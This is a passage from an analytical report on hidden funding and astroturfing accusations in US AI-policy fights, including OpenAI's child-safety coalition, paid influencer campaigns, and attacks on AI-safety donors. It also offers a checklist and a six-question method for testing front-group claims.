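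OpenAI's support for the campaign committee was also on the official record. In California, an organisation that provides at least 80% of a committee's money counts as its sponsor, and the committee must include the sponsor in its name, according to the state election regulator's *Sponsored Committee Fact Sheet* (FPPC, 2020). OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which the company signed on 22 January, gives the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI", followed by a reference to child-safety interests. Under the FPPC's *Top Contributor Disclosure by Committees Primarily Formed for State Ballot Measures*, a committee that raises $1 million or more for a state ballot measure must also submit a list of its ten largest contributors.

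The organisations that the coalition approached did not necessarily learn who funded it. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* summarises an investigation by the San Francisco Standard, which found that OpenAI funded the coalition entirely but that the coalition did not mention the company in its messages to child-safety groups or on its website. One non-profit leader spoke of "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading".

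In a post on a VPN company's blog, *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition*, Zukas (2026) relays more of the newspaper's report. Three OpenAI lawyers formed the committee on 8 January. In February its emails described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", and OpenAI's name appeared only in small print on an attached flyer. The coalition had dropped that mention too by March, when the campaign was moving from the ballot to the legislature, where the rules for flyers about ballot measures may not have applied. The emails also named state assembly members as collaborators, but these members told the newspaper that they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

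Two of the fourteen members resigned when they learned of OpenAI's connection, and a third first heard of it from the reporter. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join. According to Wilkins's Futurism article *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed*, he did not think OpenAI should set the rules for its own dealings with children. OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo. Gizmodo and Zukas both point out that Sam Altman has a second interest in the law because he has a leading role in a company that sells age verification.

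Futurism calls the coalition a front group. OpenAI clearly had the control that the term implies, but its role was only partly concealed, since anyone who looked up the committee's legal name would have seen the sponsor. Still, a small charity that gets a friendly email about children's safety is unlikely to search the state's campaign filings. The people whose reputations the coalition was using had to learn from a journalist who had paid for it.

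### Influencers who don't name their sponsor

Build American AI paid people to promote its views on TikTok and Instagram. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), an opponent's press release, reprints part of a WIRED magazine investigation. A marketing agency had invited the WIRED reporter to take part. Agencies offered up to $5,000 for a video, and the sample messages warned that China might take Americans' jobs and children's data.

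Two influencers who write about family life posted in favour of American AI around that time. They labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser, and they did not answer WIRED's questions. Their followers knew that somebody had paid but could not know that it was a lobbying group with ties to OpenAI's president, the fact that would probably have affected their judgement.

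Many posts on X lack even that label. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November 2026, found that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to share articles about AI. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies. The article identified at least two dozen campaigns, each promoting a different web page. Most attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, or otherwise argued against regulation.

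The investigation relied on the links in the posts, which sent readers through an address at mycreator.studio, so that clicks could be counted, before opening the article. Several clues connect that address to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks or sign-ups. Links that WIRED had earlier traced to the company took the same route, and many of the pages had "urban_legend" in their web address. Under the company's terms, preserved in code from 2023, creators receive a fee for each result.

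Shared tracking links are much stronger evidence of payment than posts that sound alike, which was what Model Republic had in January. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) noticed suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservatives against a bill to keep advanced chips from China. People who share a political outlook can copy one another without being paid, but they are unlikely to end up with the same company's tracking links by accident.

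The tracking links still don't show who paid Urban Legend. One post named Build American AI as its sponsor, but for most campaigns the client is a guess based on who benefited. Several campaigns promoted Nvidia's interests, but that does not prove that Nvidia ordered them. Model Republic also connects some campaigns to Innovation Council Action, partly because they promoted articles by its adviser Jordan Schachtel, who had earlier accused Humans First of astroturfing. His publisher or an admirer could have paid for those campaigns. A tracking link also does not prove that a particular influencer earned anything from a particular post.

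Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic asked three websites about sponsored articles, and none replied. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI, so someone on that side may also have used the service.

Campaign Legal Center, which treats Anthropic and OpenAI alike in its study of AI money, wants stronger laws that would make political spending easier to trace. Groups can disclose the posts they pay for without waiting for a new law, as ControlAI did with SciShow.

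### A checklist for coalitions

The law requires only a few of the disclosures below. They are based mainly on the cases above, where trouble often began because people learned about a funder only after they had lent their names or formed an opinion. The threshold of a tenth of the budget is a judgement call, and a group with only three or four donors should probably name them all. If a donor has a good reason to stay anonymous, the group can still publish the amount and a description, such as "an employee of an AI company".

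| Whom to tell | When | What to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Before they sign or lend their name | Who founded the group, who controls its board, and who gives or lends a tenth or more of its budget |
| Partners | Before they sign or lend their name | Whether a funder would profit from the demand, and whether an affiliate spends money on elections |
| Partners | Within days of a change | Any new large funder or change in the demands, with a chance to withdraw |
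| Legislators | At the first meeting | Who pays for the lobbying, and which partners have approved the exact text |
| Legislators | At the first meeting and before a vote | Any money the group or its affiliates have spent for or against them |
| The public | On the day of launch | Which organisation started the group, on what terms, and when it became independent |
| The public | From launch, with updates every quarter | The gift policy, the large donors, and any conditions on their gifts |
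| The public | In every paid post or video | The name of the group that paid, not only the word "advertisement" |
| The public | Before voting starts | The original large donors of any money that a 501(c)(4) passes to a super PAC |
| The public | As soon as the group files it | The full tax return, on the group's own website |

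## The accusation of covert influence and the replies

Critics accuse AI-safety advocates of covert influence in at least four ways. Some conservatives argue that left-leaning donors use Republican allies as cover. Some free-speech campaigners see "safety" as a new name for censorship. Critics on the left, and some people inside the movement, think safety advocacy serves the AI companies. Since September 2026, when a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic drew more than 100 million views, others have accused advocates of staging their publicity.

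Many critics make several of these charges at once, but evidence for one does not support the rest. Dustin Moskovitz's donations to Democrats, for example, have no bearing on whether mandatory safety tests would help Anthropic against its rivals.

### Left-leaning donors and conservative cover

The most detailed version of the first charge comes from the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group that published its report in late April 2026 (*Quarterly Update, Q2 2026*, 2026). The report's summary, *The $43 Billion Machine*, describes a small network of EA donors and people connected to Anthropic. It puts their spending at $5.9 billion and their further pledges at $37.8 billion. It also counts more than $611 million in political donations, including $135 million from Moskovitz, all of it to Democrats.

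The report also claims that the movement hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". The Washington Examiner quotes the report's conclusion that staff, donors and policy remained overwhelmingly Democratic.

There is little doubt that the donors lean left, and EA's members do too. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of them placed themselves on the left. Advocates have also hired Republicans to reach Republicans. In Utah, for example, the Secure AI Project hired a former speaker of the state House.

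But hiring lobbyists from the other party is normal, and the AI industry does it too. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* names the two men who run Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC. Zac Moffatt co-founded a Republican consultancy, and Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Few people would conclude from this that the industry's Democratic allies are fake. To show that the safety side's lobbyists provide "cover", a critic would need evidence that they hid who their client was, or that the Republicans working with them don't believe what they say.

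The Bull Moose Project's point about fellowships is harder to answer. Its summary describes programmes funded by Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz's grantmaker, that have placed people in Senate offices, the State Department and the Pentagon. Offices choose whether to accept a fellow, but voters may not know who funded the fellowship. That is a reason to disclose the funding, but it doesn't show that fellows take instructions from Coefficient.

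### How much of the $43 billion is AI policy

About 86% of the headline figure, $37.8 billion, is money that nobody has spent. It exactly matches a calculation in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Forbes estimated that each owned about 1.8% of the company. At Anthropic's valuation at the time, each pledge would have been worth about $5.4 billion. Because the founders pledged a share of their wealth, the total will change with the company's value, and the calculation doesn't show which causes they will choose.

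The table breaks down the total, assuming that the political donations are part of the $5.9 billion.

| Part of the total | Amount | What it consists of | Amount for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges by Anthropic's founders | $37.8 billion | An estimate of future giving | Not yet decided |
| Coefficient Giving's grants | $3.9 billion | Grants to many causes, including global health and animal welfare | Roughly $340 million to $740 million |
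| Political donations | $611 million | Money for candidates and political groups | Unknown |
| The remainder | About $1.4 billion | Other grants, lobbying and advocacy | Unknown |

The range for Coefficient depends on how recent the figures are. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists more than $4 billion in Coefficient grants since 2014, including $336 million for AI safety. That count seems to leave out most of 2025, when Coefficient gave AI safety roughly another $400 million. Together, the two amounts come to about $740 million, or 19% of the $3.9 billion.

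Not all AI-safety money goes to policy, either. Longterm Wiki reports that 68% of Coefficient's AI-safety money in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI models can do. Legislators can use those measurements, but paying for them is not lobbying. If a third of the $740 million went to policy and advocacy, that would be about $250 million, or 4% of the $5.9 billion. Other donors would add to this, but the report's total is still mostly what rich people connected to EA or Anthropic gave to any cause.

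The period is unclear too. The Washington Examiner reports that the $5.9 billion covers six years. But Transformer gives a figure close to the Bull Moose Project's $3.9 billion as the total Coefficient had ever given, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts that total at $7 billion.

Accounts also differ on which donations the report's best-known statistic covers, that 99.8% of the money went to Democrats. The summary applies it to all $611 million of political giving, but Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, applies it only to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The two groups are unlikely to have given Democrats exactly the same share. The network in the summary also includes Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, who claimed in 2022 that he had secretly given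 Republicans about as much as Democrats.

Press coverage made this worse. The Pixel Envy blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article that counted gifts to AI-safety organisations as part of the $611 million. The article also quoted Nathan Leamer of Build American AI without disclosing that his group belongs to the industry's network. Pixel Envy adds that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million. These connections are a reason to check the report's figures, but they don't make the figures wrong.

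AI's share of this money is rising. Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web, and about half will go to global health charities in what it describes as a one-off surge. AI safety may receive much of the rest. The Bull Moose Project's description of an enormous AI-policy fund is therefore misleading about past giving but could become more accurate, especially if Anthropic's founders give heavily to the same cause.

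### Sacks and the Innovation Council

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the AI Panic blog. She had mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She saw them as a movement organised from the top down.

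Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure covered efforts to study or reduce existential risk, including research, but Sacks treated the whole sum as "propaganda money". To show that the propaganda had worked, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The poll cannot show that EA money caused this gap, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including what people can safely say about a technology their government promotes.

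Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and saw enormous potential in AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, gave a better answer. He pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaire donors worry about extinction. If the donors had manufactured public opinion, the public would probably share their main fear. However, advocates have since tested messages about jobs and children and begun to use them, so Adelstein's argument is weaker for 2026 than for 2025.

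In July 2026 the accusation spread to the campaign against data centres. Curtis, writing on the conservative site Townhall, repeated claims from Innovation Council Action that a hidden left-wing network was behind the supposedly conservative opposition. The documented part of these claims is that the Center for AI Safety helped Humans First. That help does not explain why so many towns with no connection to either group oppose data centres.

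Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* points out that Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4), can keep its own donors secret. According to the article, the group became important because the White House disliked the industry's donations to Leading the Future, which supported Democrats as well as Republicans, and the Innovation Council seemed to solve that problem. So some of the people who object to AI-safety groups working with both parties also objected when the industry did it.

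### Safety as a new name for censorship

The Foundation for Freedom Online campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, meaning the researchers and officials who tried to limit false information on social media. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), it argues that some of the same people now want to oversee AI. By its account, AI companies commission safety tests, philanthropists pay journalists to cover the alarming results, and the resulting fear gives the testers more power. It adds that whoever defines a "safe" model could then influence what the model tells people about politics.

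The foundation's main example is Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who works on AI and democracy. In 2021 he sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of alternatives to banning Trump or restoring his account, including delaying his posts by seven days and having experts review them. People who wanted to see posts that broke the rules might have had to watch instructional material and answer questions about it first. Two years later OpenAI appointed Ovadya to a committee advising it on ten $100,000 grants for experiments in public decision-making about AI. Some of the questions for these experiments were about how chatbots should handle public figures and disputed opinions.

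This is a real link between regulating speech and shaping AI, but it was made through a programme at OpenAI. It does not connect Ovadya to any of the coalitions with unions, churches or conservatives. His proposals for Facebook also don't show that he wanted to restrict what chatbots say, since the grants were for finding out what the public wanted.

The foundation's evidence against METR, which tests how capable and dangerous AI models are, has even less to do with censoring political speech. The foundation objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. The foundation's concern about conflicts of interest is more serious, because investors in AI companies also support groups that assess those companies.

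The risk of censorship depends on what a rule covers. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon doesn't restrict political opinions, but any administration could abuse a law that lets an official block "unsafe" models and doesn't define "unsafe". The principles that attract a broad coalition can come closer to regulating speech than the safety advocates' original demands. The Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for labels on AI-generated content and tests of chatbots' effects on mental health, both of which affect what companies may publish or what chatbots may say.

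Some conservatives joined the coalition to prevent censorship of conservatives. Mike Davis, the lawyer who helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, warned that the moratorium would let companies ignore state laws against such censorship. A coalition that wanted to censor conservatives would have had little reason to help save those laws. The foundation's argument is therefore more useful as a warning about vague bills than as an explanation of the coalitions' goals.

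### A movement that serves the AI companies

People on the left often complain that talk of catastrophe helps the companies that supposedly threaten to cause it. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get extremely rich.

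Some experimental evidence counts against the idea that one fear crowds out another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. But the experiment can't show what happens to a movement's limited budget or a legislature's limited time. A senator who spends a year on a bill about superintelligence, for example, has less time for one about electricity prices.

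In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) questions whether advocates act on what they say they believe. Hauser runs the Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that studies corporate influence on government. He argues that if advocates think the risk of catastrophe is real, they should give up some of their preferred policies to prevent it. He is challenging those who want strict rules for AI but avoid confronting companies over other issues. Advocates could answer that taking up unrelated progressive causes would lose them Republican votes, which they also need to prevent a catastrophe.

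The accusation of serving industry also comes from inside the movement. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that EA has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and he wants "humanists" to take the lead. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine backed by the Center for AI Safety, which received millions from Moskovitz's foundation. This makes it hard to dismiss him as an opponent of AI safety, although his side would gain influence within the movement if EA lost it.

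The best evidence for Williams's view is financial. Moskovitz and Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, and the company helps to fund Public First Action. Semafor expects Coefficient to be one of the two main channels for new philanthropy funded by the AI boom, and calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives. If Semafor is right, the movement's future budget will depend partly on Anthropic's success. A funder in that position may sincerely want safety tests but be uncomfortable supporting a law that would halt the company's work.

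Sacks made the same charge from the right. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to 404 Media, and blamed the company for the wave of state AI laws. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". The Bull Moose Project later counted Hoffman among the network's main funders, although praising Anthropic isn't evidence that he shares EA's aims.

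The charge fits some members of the coalition much better than others. Public First Action asks for rules that Anthropic supports, and the company is its largest known donor. The Future of Life Institute rejects money from companies like Anthropic and wants a ban on superintelligence, which would stop the kind of work Anthropic does. Humans First asked politicians to refuse Anthropic's money. The positions of these last two groups seem unlikely to serve the company. A critic alleging industry capture should therefore check which of each group's demands would lose its funders money.

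### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on training AI models, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic because he feared AI could end humanity. Within days, politicians and the heads of AI companies were talking publicly about slowing its development. He was soon asked whether someone had planned all this.

Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon had feared AI for years and chose his moment, rather than being a programmer who became alarmed by his work. Goertzel, a well-known AI researcher, says he at first believed the popular account. He points out that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics through technology, which has reportedly taken money from EA funds. The following year Coxon reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship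 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife.

The figure comes from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings. Goertzel calls it "online gossip" because he could not find records naming the recipients, and he thinks Coxon's fears are heartfelt. Coxon's past undermines the idea that his work at Anthropic changed his mind, but a small scholarship four years earlier doesn't show that anyone told him to resign. Someone who feared AI before joining the industry could still learn something alarming there.

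On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires went further, reporting that DEY., a public relations firm with many AI-safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any third-party organisation. One unnamed source, described by Pirate Wires as having direct knowledge, said the firm had also booked Eliezer Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on the conservative forum Free Republic, reproduces Pirate Wires' announcement of the story. Pirate Wires had attacked EA before, in an essay that presents the philosophy as treating people's preference for those close to them as a defect.

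When he resigned, Coxon wrote in his post that it was "not a marketing stunt". The next day he told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Curi quotes him as saying, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." This is a good answer to the claim that he was promoting Anthropic, since he gave up what might have been a large sum. It does not answer the claim about the PR firm, because he could have given up his shares and still had professional help.

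Coxon's denial of outside help was false if DEY. had already begun working with him, but he could have been telling the truth if he hired the firm later, after journalists overwhelmed him with requests. The claim about Soares is more damaging because it implies that the firm knew about the resignation beforehand. But it comes from one anonymous source, and a firm that represents Soares would often book him for interviews about AI anyway.

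Who paid the firm also matters. An employee who resigns over safety can reasonably hire someone to handle the press, and doing so does not make his warning less accurate. If an advocacy group paid the firm and helped choose the date without telling anyone, the resignation would look more like an organised campaign presented as one person's decision. Pirate Wires' announcement does not identify who paid.

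### OpenAI's search for a hidden sponsor

A year earlier, in 2025, OpenAI had tried to find out through the courts whether Elon Musk was secretly funding or directing groups that criticised it. Musk was suing the company over its plan to change from a non-profit structure to one that gave investors more. OpenAI's lawyers used that case to demand documents from groups that had criticised the plan. NBC News counted at least seven non-profits that received subpoenas, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project.

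OpenAI's requests covered more than Musk. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, during dinner. Calvin said OpenAI requested his private messages about SB 53, a California AI-safety bill that Encode supported and that was unrelated to Musk's lawsuit. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

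OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, so it was reasonable to ask who was behind it. The question had some basis, since Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute in its early years. But Encode and the Midas Project denied that he funded them, and an old donation to the institute does not show that he controlled what it did in 2025. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great".

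No evidence of a secret campaign run by Musk has become public as a result. That doesn't settle the matter, because Encode objected to the subpoena and refused to hand over its documents. According to Calvin, OpenAI never replied to the objection. If the company had seriously expected to find proof of coordination, it would probably have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena. Its critics concluded that the purpose was to frighten them. Johnston said the subpoena made it harder for his small organisation to get insurance.

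### Who spread the accusation

After Coxon's resignation, Johnston investigated who was promoting the attacks on AI-safety groups. He published the results on 25 September as *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* in Model Republic, the Midas Project's publication (Johnston, 2026). He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts spreading the accusation. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling EA a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. He then counted how often each account used each argument on each day.

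All nine had existed for a long time and rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House or the AI industry. Some belonged to people connected to Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that helps fund Leading the Future. Johnston concluded that the charge of a coordinated influence campaign applies to the accusers as much as to their targets.

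He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, including Brian Roemmele and the "Health Ranger" Mike Adams. A few critics were on the left and thought fears about AI were industry hype.

Johnston's method supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. He selected accounts that were making the accusation and then measured how often they made it, so his data can't show what share of all the hostile posts came from people tied to the industry. The sudden rise doesn't prove coordination either. Coxon's post had 173 million views by then, and opponents of AI regulation would have responded to it without being told to. "Ties" can also mean anything from a salary to an appearance on a friendly podcast.

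The analysis does show that industry-linked accounts were among the loudest, which matters to readers who took the attacks for a spontaneous public reaction. Stronger evidence of organised promotion came in November, when Model Republic traced paid posts on related subjects through shared tracking links, though in most cases the links did not identify the client.

Johnston is a party to this dispute. The Midas Project campaigns against AI companies and is one of the groups that stand to lose if the accusation succeeds. OpenAI had subpoenaed it the year before. He may well have looked harder for the industry's connections than for those of his allies. An independent researcher could correct for this by applying the same definition of a "tie" to every account in a random sample of posts from both sides.

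### How the accusation reached the White House

The White House helped create the accusation. Sacks was already Trump's adviser when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025 and took up Weiss-Blatt's research in November. The following March he shared the essay that called Humans First an EA project. The Bull Moose Project cited his comments as evidence against Anthropic in its April report, and the New York Post then reported the findings alongside a quotation from the head of an industry group. An outsider could then find the same charge in several places and think that each source had reached it independently.

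The administration also had its own reasons to dislike Anthropic. By the time of the Bull Moose report, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had designated it a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic had sued. Hegseth accused EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. So for the Pentagon, an attack on EA was partly an attack on a supplier it had fallen out with.

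Coxon's resignation turned this into a public campaign. In mid-September a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared it. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called EA's ideology dangerous. Around the same time Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. Forlini argues that the administration was more broadly motivated by fear of losing ground to China and of a fall in the stock market, which AI companies had pushed up. She sees the attacks on EA as a way to discredit worries about AI before those worries led to new laws.

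EA was an easy target for officials because most Americans would struggle to explain what it is, and opponents can bring up its association with Bankman-Fried, a convicted fraudster. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that the name "definitely has a lot of baggage", according to The Next Web. However, attacking EA does not answer the evangelicals, unions and Trump supporters who want the same rules and have never had anything to do with it.

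Johnston thought the campaign was working in many ways, while Forlini noted that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. Both could be right, because the campaign's audience included politicians as well as the public. A Republican senator who privately supports safety tests may give more weight to how the White House describes supporters of such tests than to a national poll.

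## How to test an accusation of covert influence

A senator or union official who hears that an AI-safety group is a front can check the charge by asking six questions in order. The same questions work when the accused is an AI company. It helps to first write the accusation as a single claim, such as "the Center for AI Safety controls Humans First and hides it", because "covert influence" can mean anything from a secret owner to an unpublicized donation.

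The word "astroturf" has been vague from the start. *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026), an article in the *International Journal of Communication*, credits it to the Texas senator Lloyd Bentsen. In 1985 he received many letters against his plan to raise alcohol taxes and dismissed them as "generated mail". The alcohol lobby may have written and posted the letters itself or paid others to do so. It may also have written letters for ordinary citizens to sign and send, in which case the senders were real and presumably agreed with the contents.

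For his 2014 book *Grassroots for Hire*, the sociologist Edward Walker used interviews, surveys and public records to study consultants who are paid to mobilise citizens. Large companies hire them to fight regulation or protest, and some advocacy groups now hire them too. Many of the citizens are sincere, so their sincerity can't settle whether a campaign is astroturf. Walker also found that deceptive campaigns often fail.

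### Who decides?

The records to look for are the incorporation papers, the list of directors and the grant or loan agreement. They should show who can dismiss the group's leader, veto a public position or demand the money back.

OpenAI has funded two very different efforts on children and AI. Its lawyers formed the committee behind the child-safety coalition in California. In November 2026 it committed $2 million to an international research network whose teams control their conclusions and can publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). If researchers in that network later praise an OpenAI product, the grant is a reason to read their work carefully, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI chose the conclusion.

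A shared funder is weak evidence of covert influence, because the donor may have looked for groups that already held the same opinion. A decision that the funder would probably have disliked, such as the visa restrictions in Humans First's platform, is more informative. It suggests that the group acted independently in that case, but it doesn't rule out control over other decisions.

### Was the link published, admitted, left unsaid or denied?

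Press releases, official filings and archived copies of a group's website can show whether the group disclosed its funders. The archived copies matter because a group can add a funder's name to its site after a journalist calls. Each finding should be dated, since a group may disclose nothing in March and everything in May.

Admitting a connection when asked is worth less than publishing it, because the admission reaches only the person who asked. A group may stay silent deliberately, but a new one with only a few staff may not have thought about disclosure. The exact words of a denial matter, because someone who denies taking a billionaire's money has not denied taking a loan from a charity the billionaire funded.

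The first two answers determine whether "front group" is the right term, since a front requires both control and concealment. If a donor hides a gift but does not control the group, the problem is poor disclosure.

### Did the ally hold the view before the money came?

Dated speeches, articles, votes and union resolutions can show whether a group held its position before the alleged influence began. Randi Weingarten's teachers' union, for example, already had its own rules for AI in schools. She told The Verge, in an interview that AIChief reproduces, that the union and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it".

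Jordan Schachtel accused Humans First of astroturfing, but he accepts in The Dossier that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck reached their views through their own conservative and biblical outlook. He writes that the coalition's architects "didn't build these views. They harvested them." If he is right, nobody manufactured the two men's opinions, but that doesn't settle his complaint about the group's origins.

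Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, has a less clear record on AI than Joe Allen, who had covered it for years. In a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald, she traced her involvement to the "monster of social media" and to how little regulation there was. Her distrust of technology companies therefore seems older than her job, but her interest in AI may not be. A recent interest wouldn't make her a hired voice, because people often take up a cause after someone recruits them. But even an ally with a long record may change which bill they support, or how loudly they support it, after receiving money.

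### Was any public statement false?

Testing an accusation of covert influence requires comparing the exact statement at issue with a filing, a contract or a recording. It helps to separate false statements from true but misleading ones, and to note what each is about. For instance, FLI's mistaken claim that the AFL-CIO had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration was about a signatory, not a hidden sponsor. Schachtel's essay repeats the error.

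To call a false statement a lie, an accuser needs evidence that the speaker knew it was false, such as an earlier email in which the speaker said otherwise.

### Did the partners know?

The best records are the invitations and emails that partners received before they agreed to be named as supporters. If these are private, an investigator should question several partners separately, since some may be embarrassed or may have forgotten.

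A public filing does not prove that partners knew who the sponsor was. In March 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups urged OpenAI to withdraw its California ballot measure (EPIC 2026), so they clearly knew who was behind it. Around that time, other organisations were joining the OpenAI-funded coalition without knowing of OpenAI's role. A partner's ignorance also does not prove that the sponsor meant to deceive, because people sometimes overlook disclosures.

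### Does the accuser accept the same standard?

This question applies the first two to the accuser's own side. Schachtel later advised Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that promotes Trump's AI agenda and has attacked Humans First over its funding. Innovation Council Action's head, the former White House official Taylor Budowich, does not plan to name the group's own contributors, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*.

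The group's spending is hard to check too. It announced a $100 million campaign in March, but almost three months later Transformer could find no federal election spending and no advertisements on Meta or Google. Its YouTube video had 15 views. The group may have spent money in ways that will appear only in its tax return.

An accuser who fails this test may still be right. Schachtel correctly identified the people who incorporated Humans First, and his later job doesn't change that. The test is more useful for deciding how much independent checking a claim needs and whether the accuser wants a rule for everyone or only for opponents.

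### What happens when a hidden sponsor is revealed

Experiments suggest that front groups harm more than the people they deceive. In *Poisoning the Well*, Walker and Le ran two survey experiments about a local advocacy group that turned out to be a front, for a corporation in one experiment and a think tank in the other. Some participants read that the sponsor had an excellent reputation, others that it had a poor one, and others nothing about its reputation. In both experiments, learning about the front lowered trust in advocacy groups overall, including groups that had done nothing wrong. The drops were statistically significant, meaning they were unlikely to be due to chance, but they may have been small.

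Lock and Seele used short written scenarios to compare astroturfing with open grassroots lobbying. Participants judged the astroturfing organisation barely trustworthy or authentic and associated it with manipulation. Those who thought the practice was common judged the organisation more harshly.

In an earlier experiment, Charles Cho and colleagues tested whether astroturf works while it remains hidden. They built imitation websites about global warming, some in the style of astroturf groups and others in the style of grassroots groups, and tested the sites on more than 200 undergraduates, according to DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing*. Students who used the astroturf sites became less certain about what causes global warming. This result is compatible with Walker's finding that deceptive campaigns often fail, since a website can create doubt in a reader without changing a law.

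These effects probably run in the same direction in AI politics, but their size may differ. Walker and Le's participants read about one local group and were told as fact who sponsored it. A teachers' union has elected leaders and members who have known it for years, so it might lose less trust. In the AI dispute, people also hear both an accusation and a denial, often from politicians they already like or dislike, and many will believe their own side.

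None of these experiments tested legislators, but Walker and Le found that distrust spread to uninvolved groups. This makes it more plausible that officials would also discount genuine opposition, as Anton Leicht feared. The result also suggests that a false accusation could do similar harm if enough people believed it.

### Five cases

In the table, "unknown" means that no public record settles the question. It should not count for or against the accused.

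| Case | Who decides? | How did the link come out? | Earlier view? | False statement? | Did partners know? | Accuser's own standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans First | Center for AI Safety staff at first, now apparently Kremer; loan terms unknown | Unsaid on website, admitted when asked | Allen yes; Kremer on AI unknown | None shown | Unknown for most | Schachtel's later group hides its donors |
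| Pro-Human AI Declaration | FLI chose the guests, who ratified the text; authors of clauses unknown | Published | Yes for the teachers' union and Bannon | Yes, on a signatory and a poll ranking | Knew the convener, not the other guests | As above |
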